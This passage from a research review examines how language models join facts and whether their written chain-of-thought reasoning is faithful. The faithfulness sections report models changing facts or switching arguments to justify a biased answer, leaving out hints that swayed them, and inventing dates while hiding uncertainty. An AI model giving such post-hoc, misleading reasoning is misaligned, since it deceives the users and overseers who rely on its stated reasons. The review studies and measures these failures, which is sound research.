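Wang and colleagues also used invented facts. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, or 40,000 in all. Two facts form a chain when the first leads to the entity that the second is about. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus a random selection of the chains formed from 95% of the facts. The other 5% of facts never appeared in a chain.

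Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all language models, on chains of two facts. After about 14,000 steps it got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on chains it hadn't seen had never exceeded 9.2%. It had mostly memorized the chains in its training data. Most researchers would stop at this point, since the model has little left to fit. Wang and colleagues continued for about 50 times as many steps, and accuracy on the unseen chains rose to almost 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

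The proposed explanation is that a network can fit the data in two ways, one that is quicker to learn and one that stores less. In this run, the data had 7.2 chains for each of the 38,000 facts that could form chains, or about 274,000 chains. Memorizing everything means storing these and the 40,000 single facts, about 314,000 items in total. A network that works out the chains from single facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less.

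The explanation implies that a higher ratio of chains to facts should speed up the change, and it did. With 18 chains per fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen chains before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. But each entity has about 19 facts that can form chains, so each fact can start about 19 chains, and a ratio of 18 means the training data contained about 95% of all possible chains. Ordinary text presumably states only a tiny share of the two-hop conclusions that follow from its facts.

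After 2 million training steps, the model still could not join facts it had been trained on only separately. Its accuracy on chains of these facts was zero, although it could recall each one.

### Why a chain needs the second fact in a different place

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network to find out why. They translated its intermediate states into the words they most resembled. They also replaced single states with those from a run on a different question, to see which replacements changed the answer. After grokking, the network handled a chain in two stages. For comparison questions, which they tested separately, the stages were different:

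```
Chain (serial circuit)
  layers 0-5:  Barack + wife ----> Michelle
  layers 5-8:  Michelle + born --> 1964

Comparison (parallel circuit)
  layers 0-5:  A + age --> 12      B + age --> 7
  layers 5-8:  12 against 7 --> A is older
```

A transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order, and each layer normally stores facts in its own weights. The network can't look up Michelle's birth year until it has identified Michelle, and by then the text has already passed through the lower layers. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact that she was born in 1964. They learn it only if some chain in the training data uses the fact as its second step. If the fact appears only on its own, it stays in the lower layers, where the network can use it to answer a direct question but not to complete a chain.

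The same problem seems to occur in ordinary language models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of their internals in which the models found the bridge entity but their higher layers often didn't use it.

For comparisons, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 on each of 20 attributes, such as age. The model had to say whether the first entity's value was lower than, equal to or higher than the second's. They again included some facts, this time 10%, in the training data only on their own, never as part of a comparison. Here too, the model had to train far past the point where it fit the training data, but afterwards it could also compare entities using these facts.

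Chain and comparison questions both take two stages, so the number of stages can't explain the difference. The second stage of a chain is another lookup, which could need any of the 40,000 facts. The second stage of a comparison needs only the order of 20 values, which form just 400 ordered pairs however many entities there are. Once the upper layers have learned this order from some entities, they can apply it to any value that the lower layers supply. The lower layers store a new fact about age in the same way as the old ones, so the model can use it in comparisons.

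Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model never saw the values of certain entities, only some of their comparisons with others. On questions that compared two such entities, it scored 99.3%, against 33.3% for guessing. It had worked out most of the missing values from the comparisons. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell whether their model compared countries by area or had learned a ranking from comparison sentences. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, at least, the model learned something close to the values themselves from comparisons.

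### Whether this conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li

Allen-Zhu and Li found that their small model was close to chance when it had to compare people's fields of study without writing the fields down first. Its accuracy stayed near chance even with 2.5 million training questions, far more than it should take to learn the order of 100 fields.

Their tests of a single fact suggest that the second lookup wasn't the main obstacle. Even after 25,000 practice questions, a model that gave everyone's birth month perfectly couldn't learn to say whether the month was even or odd unless it wrote the month first. That question takes one lookup and one very simple operation. Models that gave someone's full birth date correctly could also struggle to give the year alone. The biographies put the month and day before the year, and the model apparently had to produce them in that order. Adding practice questions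 with written steps didn't improve the answers models gave without writing the steps.

Both comparison tests relied on facts that the model had seen in training but never in a comparison. Wang and colleagues mixed single facts with comparisons from the start and continued training long after the model had fitted them. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained their model on biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) using comparisons between some of the people. The biographies were written in sentences, while Wang and colleagues used one symbol for each entity and value.

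The results don't contradict each other, but they support different conclusions. Allen-Zhu and Li show that a model with all the facts may not learn to compare them from questions added later. They also suggest that this weakness may be inherent in generative language models, but the parallel circuit is good evidence against that, since an ordinary transformer learned it. Neither experiment shows which difference in training matters most. The results from Chan and colleagues suggest it is the mixture of text, because their model switched from relying on word order to comparing true areas much sooner when comparison sentences made up 1% of its training text.

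Still, a model that could learn the parallel circuit may not use it. The open models that Lehmann and colleagues tested often based their answers on the order of the names, even when their own numbers would have given the right answer.

### Whether the circuits work with new facts

If the model fails because its upper layers lack a copy of the second fact, a network that uses the same weights for both stages should avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers improved performance on chains of facts that the model had seen only separately.

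He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested such a network on the same kind of data, again with 2,000 entities and 5% of the facts kept out of chains. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to find the right bridge entity for chains made from those separate facts, but it didn't reliably turn the bridge entity into an answer until after a million steps. They then trained another copy on data in which all of those facts also appeared in chains, in both positions. This copy reached the same internal route within 300,000 steps. This suggests that long training gradually connects more of the stored facts to a route the network formed early on, rather than teaching it a new way of reasoning.

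He and colleagues also found that a model can reach high accuracy without taking the intended route. When the extra chains used the separate facts only in the second position, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity never appeared in the middle layers. They call this fake grokking.

To see how well the learned route transfers, they taught the finished networks 2,000 new facts about the old entities, without any chains that used them:

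| Where the chain needs the new fact | What happened |
|---|---|
| First lookup | The network often found the right bridge entity and could answer at once |
| Second lookup | The network found the bridge entity but not the answer |
| Either, after fake grokking | The network memorized the new facts but couldn't join them to old ones |

The network therefore still had trouble with the second lookup despite its shared weights. Shared weights allow one stored fact to serve both lookups, but the network still has to learn to find that fact from an internal state instead of from a name in the question. He and colleagues say their findings may not hold for ordinary transformers. They tested only chains, so their doubts about transfer don't extend to the parallel circuit.

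Karmim and colleagues tried to improve ordinary transformers by changing their training text. They added sentences and data entries that joined two facts, but only for people in one group. When these additions left the friend unnamed, as the questions do, accuracy on two-hop questions about that group rose to 54% with sentences and 71% with data entries. Used alone, additions that always named the friend gave only 2% accuracy. A mixture of all these formats except single-fact data entries did best, at 76%. Some of these gains may come from memorization, since the additions could include the same combination of facts that a question asked about.

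For people outside that group, accuracy stayed at 1–2% whatever the researchers added. Forgetting can't explain this, because in one condition a model built like Meta's Llama 3 correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about those people but only 1% of the two-hop ones. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

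Large models can show the same pattern. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't join two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. This fits the two-lookup account if the real fact had already appeared in many combinations in ordinary training text. HotpotQA's bridge entities came from popular Wikipedia pages, so facts about them are probably among the easiest for models to use as a second step.

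### What the newest models change

Most of this evidence comes from small models or from models that are now two or more generations old. The strongest models of late 2025 could already answer, in a single pass, many two-hop questions that GPT-4 had nearly always missed. One question of this type is "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Mozart died?" (He died at 35, and the element is bromine.) Hardly any text mentions Mozart and bromine together, so a model is unlikely to know the answer as a single fact. The same models did better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain with as many lookups. The two circuits would explain this difference, because a model can recall the numbers for a sum in parallel.

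OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better still. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the longest tasks, by the time people need for them, that a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT). The result agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which was based on mathematics alone. The same researchers had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 tests, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Its gains were especially clear on tasks with steps that depend on each other, including lookups in which each result leads to the next. A time horizon covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't measure the compositionality gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a transformer can't carry out a chain of steps internally.

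Part of the improvement comes from better training in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when they are better at predicting ordinary text, and that some architecture changes also help. This suggests that the earlier finding that the gap doesn't shrink with scale may not extend to much larger models.

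The ability does seem to emerge late. In a November 2026 paper, Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text and gave them about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the facts were in the prompt, so missing copies in the upper layers can't explain the failures. These models had to learn to take a second step even when they didn't need to recall anything.

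A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once, so a fact that comes too late for the second lookup on the first pass is available on the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that networks would need something like this to join facts they had only seen separately. Many people believe that Astra is looped too, but Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a rumour. Looping alone may not be enough, because the network that He and colleagues tested reused its weights in much the same way and still failed when it needed a new fact for the second lookup.

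## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

GPT-4 often failed to compare two birth dates unless it wrote them down first, which suggests that the written dates helped produce the answer. But a model can also reach an answer first and then write reasons that fit it. The text may look equally convincing in both cases, so checking it hop by hop, as Yadav and colleagues did, can't show whether the answer or the reasons came first.

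Comparison questions make it easier to investigate whether written reasoning produces the answer because they divide into clear steps. "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" requires two dates and a comparison, so researchers can change one date in the written reasoning and know what answer should follow. They can also swap the two names in the question, which reverses the correct answer.

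### What faithful reasoning requires

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. The table applies them to reasoning that gives 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, then concludes "yes".

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
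|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step matters to the answer | The answer stays "yes" when someone changes 1996 to 2010 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the steps | The model answers "yes" because the user hinted at it |
| Completeness | The text covers every important influence | The model uses the dates but also leans towards "yes" on all questions about bands |
| Soundness | The steps follow correct rules of reasoning | The text treats 2004 as earlier than 1996 |

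Soundness differs from the other three conditions because a model that reasons badly could still write down exactly what it did. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness isn't strictly necessary, although they also describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. They expect the text to cover the factors that made a difference, but not everything that happens inside the network.

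### Answering the parts separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used HotpotQA to compare three ways of getting a model to reason in writing. They worked at Anthropic and tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, so their scores are out of date. They sampled 300 of the yes/no questions, because the others didn't suit a multiple-choice test. The prompt gave the question and the two options without any Wikipedia paragraphs, so the model had to answer from memory.

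- In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes its steps in one go and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a sub-question, answers it, writes the next one, and so on. Everything stays in one text, so the model can see the original question throughout.
- In factored decomposition, it writes a list of sub-questions and then answers each in a separate context. If one sub-question needs the answer to another, the model fills that answer in before the next round. Finally, it gets all the sub-questions and their answers and uses them to answer the original question.

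When a model answers "When was Paramore formed?" in a separate context, its input doesn't mention the comparison with The Shins, so it can't pick a date to fit the answer it was already likely to give to the comparison.

The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA and the average over four tasks. The other three tasks are multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, school science and common misconceptions.

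| Method | HotpotQA | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No written steps, with worked examples in the prompt | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Chain of thought | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| Factored decomposition | 83.0 | 81.8 |

Writing out steps raised scores on HotpotQA by up to 10 points. The scores of the two methods that use a single text differed by two questions out of 300. Factored decomposition did worse, partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question.

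Radhakrishnan and colleagues then tested how much the answers depended on the written steps:

| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the steps short: sensitivity score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Inserting an error: answers that changed | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Examples that always had answer A: change in accuracy | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
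| User suggests a wrong answer: change in accuracy | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

The first test cut the model's reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. A curve shows how often, at each cutoff, that answer matched the one the model gave with all its steps. The score is the area above the curve, so it is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer.

For the second, they had the same model, in a separate context, rewrite one step to contain a mistake. The model then continued the reasoning from the faulty step and answered. They repeated this for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning.

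The last two tests add a hint. In one, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was A, and the researchers counted only questions where A was wrong. In the other, the user said they thought a particular wrong option was correct. The model didn't mention either hint in the reasoning that the researchers read. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the hint influenced the model's answers and that the written reasoning left this out.

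Factored decomposition did best on all four tests, though the researchers attribute its 2.1-point gain to noise. They report the faithfulness results for each task only as charts and short descriptions. For inserted errors, the three methods ranked in the same order on every task. When the steps were cut short, the HotpotQA results were close to the average. The researchers warn that the hint results for HotpotQA are probably skewed because its questions have only two options. If the right answer is "yes", a hint that the answer is "no" also tells the model that "yes" is wrong.

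### What a changed answer shows

Inserting an error into the reasoning can fail to show that a model used that reasoning to answer a comparison question. If the error changes the year The Shins formed from 1996 to 1998, the band still formed before Paramore, so a model that relied completely on the dates would keep its answer and be counted as ignoring its reasoning. The 9.6% for chain of thought may therefore understate how often the model used its steps. Comparing the methods is safer but not entirely fair, because a decomposition consists of little more than the two dates and an error is more likely to change one of them.

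A model may also keep its answer because it knew the answer before writing any steps. Here the model got 77% of the HotpotQA questions right with no steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that giving the same answer with and without steps, which some researchers treat as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, often does not coincide with it. Models mostly gave the same answer both ways when they held a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their belief was weak.

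Corrupting written reasoning may change a model's answer only because the model copies a final answer stated in the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the steps of solutions to school maths problems and gave them to a model with 3 billion parameters. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by 4 points when Garcia first removed just that line. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. This effect was strong in models of up to 7 billion parameters, weaker at 14 billion and almost gone at 32 billion.

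Garcia's experiment tests how a model reads finished reasoning, which may differ from how it writes reasoning. Fewer than 5% of the final answers were settled early in the writing. So a model could work through its steps while writing them and still copy the last line when given the finished text.

### Asking the question both ways

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints or editing what the models wrote. They asked ordinary factual questions in both directions, such as whether Buffalo, New York, has a larger area than Lota, Chile, and whether Lota has a larger area than Buffalo. The study first appeared in 2025, and the final version came out at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

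The questions cover 29 properties, including the length of books, the release dates of films, people's dates of birth and death, and the latitude of towns. To make them hard, the questions ask only about things that ChatGPT-4o rated 5 or lower for fame on a ten-point scale. The two values in a pair had to differ by between 5% and 25% of the property's range. Another filter based on ChatGPT-4o removed pairs where giving the same answer to both questions wouldn't be a contradiction. This left 4,834 reversed pairs, or 9,668 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no".

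The study covered 15 models from six companies, plus a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text. The prompt told each model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each response and recorded the answer.

The researchers count a pair as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

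1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model leans towards "yes" or "no" on the whole group of questions with the same property and wording, such as all the questions asking whether one book is shorter than another. The share of "yes" answers must be at least 5 points away from 50%.
3. The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose right answer goes against that lean.

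One pair compares the Ajay River in India, at about 23° north, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24° south. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question 200 times in a closer look at this pair:

| Question | Right answer | Times it answered "no" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro? | no | 198 of 200 | 99% |
| Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River? | yes | 126 of 200 | 37% |

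The gap is 62 points, so the pair meets the first criterion. To meet the other two, the model's answers to all the "south of" questions about natural features must also lean towards "no".

The first criterion amounts to asking how often the model gives the same answer to both questions. If $a$ is the accuracy on the question whose answer is "no" and $b$ the accuracy on the other, the share of "no" answers across both is

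$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A gap of 50 points means that 75% of the answers are the same, or 15 of 20 when the model answers each question ten times. In the Ajay River case, 81% of the answers were "no".

A model that is simply wrong about a fact doesn't meet this criterion. If it always placed the Ajay River in the far south, it would get both questions wrong, and the gap would be zero. A model that guesses could meet it by luck. If it tossed a coin for all 20 answers, the gap would reach 50 points about 4% of the time. The second criterion removes most of these cases, because coin tosses are unlikely to produce a lean over a large group of questions.

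A mild lean toward one answer is harder to rule out. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and says "no" 60% of the time whichever way round the question is asked. The true gap is 20 points, but with ten answers to each question, about 13% of such pairs would reach a 50-point gap by chance. To check for this, Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 answers per question for the unfaithful pairs in the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the criteria. They didn't do this for the models with the highest rates, but when they counted only five answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed at about 13%. If that rate had come mostly from mild leans, it should have risen.

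### How often the models contradicted themselves

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

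The lowest rate is two pairs out of 4,834. Thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much as it made the Qwen3 models tested by Lehmann and colleagues less dependent on fame and word order. But the lowest rate is also partly due to Claude's reluctance to answer. With the smaller thinking budget, it gave at least one response without a clear yes or no to 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget. With the larger budget, it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had previously said that it lacked the information.

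Ambiguous questions could also explain some of the low rates. One of the researchers checked a sample of the final questions by hand and judged 2.0% of the pairs ambiguous, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 4.3%. That is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and every model below it in the table. Earlier versions of the dataset, with weaker filters, had produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, so much of what the researchers first measured was ambiguity. Ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%, however, and it doesn't fully explain some of the individual cases. One of the unfaithful pairs for the 64,000-token version is about whether the Venezuelan city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad in Ukraine. Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 26.98 km² and English Wikipedia as 59.39 km², but Claude said "yes" in both directions and tended to bring up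 the smaller area when that supported a "yes".

The low rates are therefore best read as close to zero. The higher ones are good evidence that some widely used models of 2024 and 2025 systematically contradicted themselves.

### What the models wrote

The models often altered the facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and "yes" again when the titles were swapped. It always put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages. It put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages in 7 of 10 answers to the first question, but at about 600 in all 10 answers to the second.

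In other cases the models switched arguments. When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared latitudes and correctly answered "no". When asked the reverse, it often wrote that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. Gemini 1.5 Pro did something similar with Californian ZIP codes. To support a "yes", it sometimes wrote that the codes increase from west to east, and for the swapped question, that they increase from east to west.

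Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to sort the unfaithful pairs by pattern. Across the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, a median of 52% of pairs showed altered facts without switched arguments, and 18% showed switched arguments without altered facts. The sorting was only moderately reliable, and the mixture varied widely between models. A third pattern was answer flipping, where the reasoning is the same for both questions and only the final word is wrong. Asked whether the Syrian village of Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that it is, then answered "no".

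In this last pattern, unlike the others, the written steps are right but the answer doesn't follow from them. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Qwen3-32B under pressure to change its answers. In about half the cases where its answer first flipped, its written reasoning was still correct. With thinking turned off, the mismatch mostly disappeared, but the model changed its answers more often.

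### Whether the bias comes first

Arcuschin and colleagues think that these models often start with a bias towards "yes" or "no" for a kind of question and then write reasoning to justify that answer. To check this, they trained simple linear predictors (probes) on the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B as it processed the prompt, before it had written anything. Each probe estimated how often the model would answer "yes" to that kind of question. They tested each probe on a property left out of its training data, and the best one explained about two thirds of the variation in the share of "yes" answers.

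This shows that information about the lean is present before the reasoning starts. It doesn't show that the lean causes the answers, which the researchers leave to future work. The probe also predicts the average for a group of questions, not individual answers. It worked best at the prompt's colon. The prompt's fixed wording has only one colon, between the topic (such as "movies") and the question. If the researchers used that one, the probe was reading the model's lean on a topic before the model had processed the items to compare.

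Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested what causes a model's answer in five small models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using two-option questions such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe on the model's internal state just before it started writing predicted the final answer well on three of the four tasks. In most cases it scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the internal state toward the opposite answer often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions.

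When models were pushed towards an answer, their written reasoning changed to match it. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Predictions were weaker on the fourth task, logical deduction, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. Written steps also helped most on that task, as we would expect if the models were working out the answer as they wrote. In a reasoning model, the same kind of push rarely changed the answer.

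A small model can therefore choose an answer first and justify it afterwards, but this depends on the task. Cox and colleagues didn't test comparisons of two recalled values. If written steps matter most on questions that models can't answer without them, then a model's answers about obscure films or rivers might depend on its written reasoning more than its answers about sport do.

### The rival explanation

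Another possible explanation for the reversed pairs is that changing the order of the names changes which facts a model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, and it fits some cases well. When asked whether Zhao E, a woman from ancient China, died before the Italian cardinal Bernard degli Uberti, GPT-4o always identified her as a figure of the Han dynasty. With the names swapped, it identified her as a twelfth-century poet in 6 of 10 answers. It still answered correctly in 7 of those 10, so the change of identity didn't consistently support one conclusion.

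Arcuschin and colleagues reply that recall can't be the cause in the 18% of unfaithful pairs where only the arguments switched, because the model had the same facts both times and used them differently. They add that where the facts did change, they tended to change in the direction that kept the answer the same, and that the probe found signs of the bias before any fact had appeared in the text.

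The first point is the strongest, although it covers a minority of cases and relies on a model to sort the pairs. The second is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers selected pairs in which the answers stayed the same, so an accident of recall would pass the filter only if it kept the answer the same. The lean across whole groups of questions makes accidents a poor explanation overall, but the wording itself could bias recall. For example, "Was this film released later than *Taal*?" might make the model more likely to recall a late date.

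The example of *Taal*, an Indian film from 1999, shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking said "yes" in all 25 answers when asked whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, a Tamil film, and in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It kept *Taal* at 1999 and moved *Puratchikkaaran* to before or after 1999 as needed. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it said it didn't know or gave years ranging from 1987 to 2014. The model had no stored date to recall, so the question must have influenced the one it invented. In 8 of the 25 answers to each comparison question, the model admitted uncertainty about the dates in its thinking but never in its final response.

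Models also show biases tied to wording on other kinds of question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English tended to say "no" whether the question was "do you agree" or "do you disagree". In the reversed pairs, the direction of the bias depended on the topic, so it can't come from a general tendency to say one word.

### What consistency cannot prove

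A model that gives opposite answers to a reversed pair has passed a necessary test, but it may have done so without comparing anything. The table shows what several strategies would produce:

| How the model answers | Answers to the reversed pair | Would the pair count as unfaithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the right values | Opposite, both right | No |
| Compares wrong values that stay the same | Opposite, both right or both wrong | No |
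| Treats the more famous river as the longer one | Opposite, both right or both wrong | No |
| Treats the river it reads first as the longer one | The same | Yes |
| Prefers "yes" for this kind of question | The same | Yes |

The important case is a model that chooses its answer by fame. Swapping the names doesn't change which river is more famous, so the model's answers stay consistent, and its written reasoning could contain two lengths made up to fit them. Reversed pairs are good at exposing a preference for a word or a position, but exposing reliance on fame requires balanced questions like those of Lehmann and colleagues.

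Arcuschin and colleagues call what they measure "behavioural faithfulness" and say that it isn't enough to show that the text reflects the model's internal process. They also suggest penalizing models in training for giving the same answer to contradictory questions. That might well reduce contradictions, but it would make the test less informative, because a model could learn to keep its answers consistent without learning to base them on its written steps.

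Barez and colleagues pair other failures with tests that could detect them. Adding hints or reordering the answer options exposes a bias that the written reasoning omits. Reading the text is enough to find an error that the model silently corrects, such as a date that changes between steps. Finding a hidden shortcut that leads to the same answer as the written steps requires looking inside the model. In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a rough total, but when asked how, it described carrying digits. The equivalent for a comparison question would be a model that already had an internal estimate of which band was older before it wrote out two correct dates. Reversing the question would not reveal the shortcut, because both routes give the same answer.

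Not every gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation is deception. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning that leaves out a shortcut the model used as incomplete rather than false, and it may still be useful if someone checks it. They also cite work arguing that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

### Newer models

The newest models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, from spring 2025. Related tests of later models suggest that the order and wording of a comparison still matter, though none of these tests repeats the reversed pairs.

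*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of comparisons that formed a chain and reworded some of them without changing their meaning, for example changing "A is before B" to "B is after A". GPT-5 got 90.5% right when the reworded statements came mostly from one end of the chain and 82.8% when the same number of reworded statements came from random places along it. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so a change in recalled facts can't explain the difference. However, the chains could be very long, and the task is much harder than comparing two things.

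*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when the two items in a pair appeared in the opposite order. The range covers three versions of the test:

| Model | Pairs with a different answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7–15.7% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 9.8–21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.2–28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.7–54.2% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.04% to 13.49% for reversed pairs, because they count any pair whose answer changed once, while Arcuschin and colleagues required a large gap over 20 answers and a matching bias across the group of questions. The task also tested how much weight models give to information linked to group membership, rather than their factual knowledge. The figures do show that recent models can still be sensitive to order, so a model's consistency on factual comparisons has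 to be measured because general ability doesn't guarantee it.

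## What a HotpotQA score says about current models

Most researchers who use HotpotQA now report how many final answers match the reference, without swapping the names in a question or checking the written reasoning. Some build retrieval systems, which find documents for a language model to read. Others build search agents, language models that can run a search, read the results and search again. Researchers also train search agents on HotpotQA with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Search-R1 (2025) and most of its successors reward a correct final answer, so the answer score is used both to train the agents and to evaluate them.

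That score mixes four things:

- what the model remembers from training
- whether it finds the right documents
- whether it combines the facts in them
- whether it words the answer as the reference does

### What a model can answer without documents

Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, measured how much of a HotpotQA score a model can get without documents. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, with minimal thinking. Their system, also called GRASP, splits a question into single-hop sub-questions and gives each to an agent that searches a graph of names, short factual statements and source passages. For the HotpotQA test, they pooled the paragraphs that come with 1,000 questions into a set of 9,811 passages. Searching this set is much easier than searching the five million introductions of the full wiki setting.

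The table gives exact match (EM) scores. The competing system in the last row, IRCoT with HippoRAG2, alternates between writing out its reasoning and searching a different kind of graph.

| What Gemini 3 Flash had | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| Results of one search | 57.2 | 36.1 | 26.6 |
| GRASP | 63.1 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG2 | 67.8 | 71.7 | 47.8 |

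Not all of the 39.5% comes from memory. About a fifth of HotpotQA's development questions are comparisons, and a model that guessed between the two candidates in each would gain up to 10 points. Answering from memory can also involve reasoning, because a model that remembers two facts still has to combine them.

GRASP scored 23.6 points above Gemini's closed-book score on HotpotQA and 32.7 points above it on MuSiQue. Assuming GRASP kept every answer that Gemini got right without documents, 63% of its correct answers on HotpotQA needed no documents, compared with 35% on MuSiQue. HotpotQA is therefore less informative, because fewer of its points separate a system that finds and joins facts from one that doesn't. But on the same assumption, GRASP solved a similar share of the questions Gemini couldn't answer alone, 39% on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue. The assumption is only approximate, because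 documents can also make answers worse. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one search lowered Gemini's score by 3.5 points.

The second row of the table gives a stronger reason to doubt HotpotQA as a test of reasoning. One search added 17.7 of the 23.6 points, so GRASP's planning and repeated searching added only 5.9, compared with 23.9 on MuSiQue. Likely reasons are HotpotQA's single-paragraph shortcuts and its small pool, where one search can often return both gold paragraphs.

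Jenkins and colleagues also propose giving less credit for questions a model can answer from memory. They ask the model each question ten times without documents. If it is right a share $r$ of the time, a correct answer by the full system earns

$$w = -\log_2 r.$$

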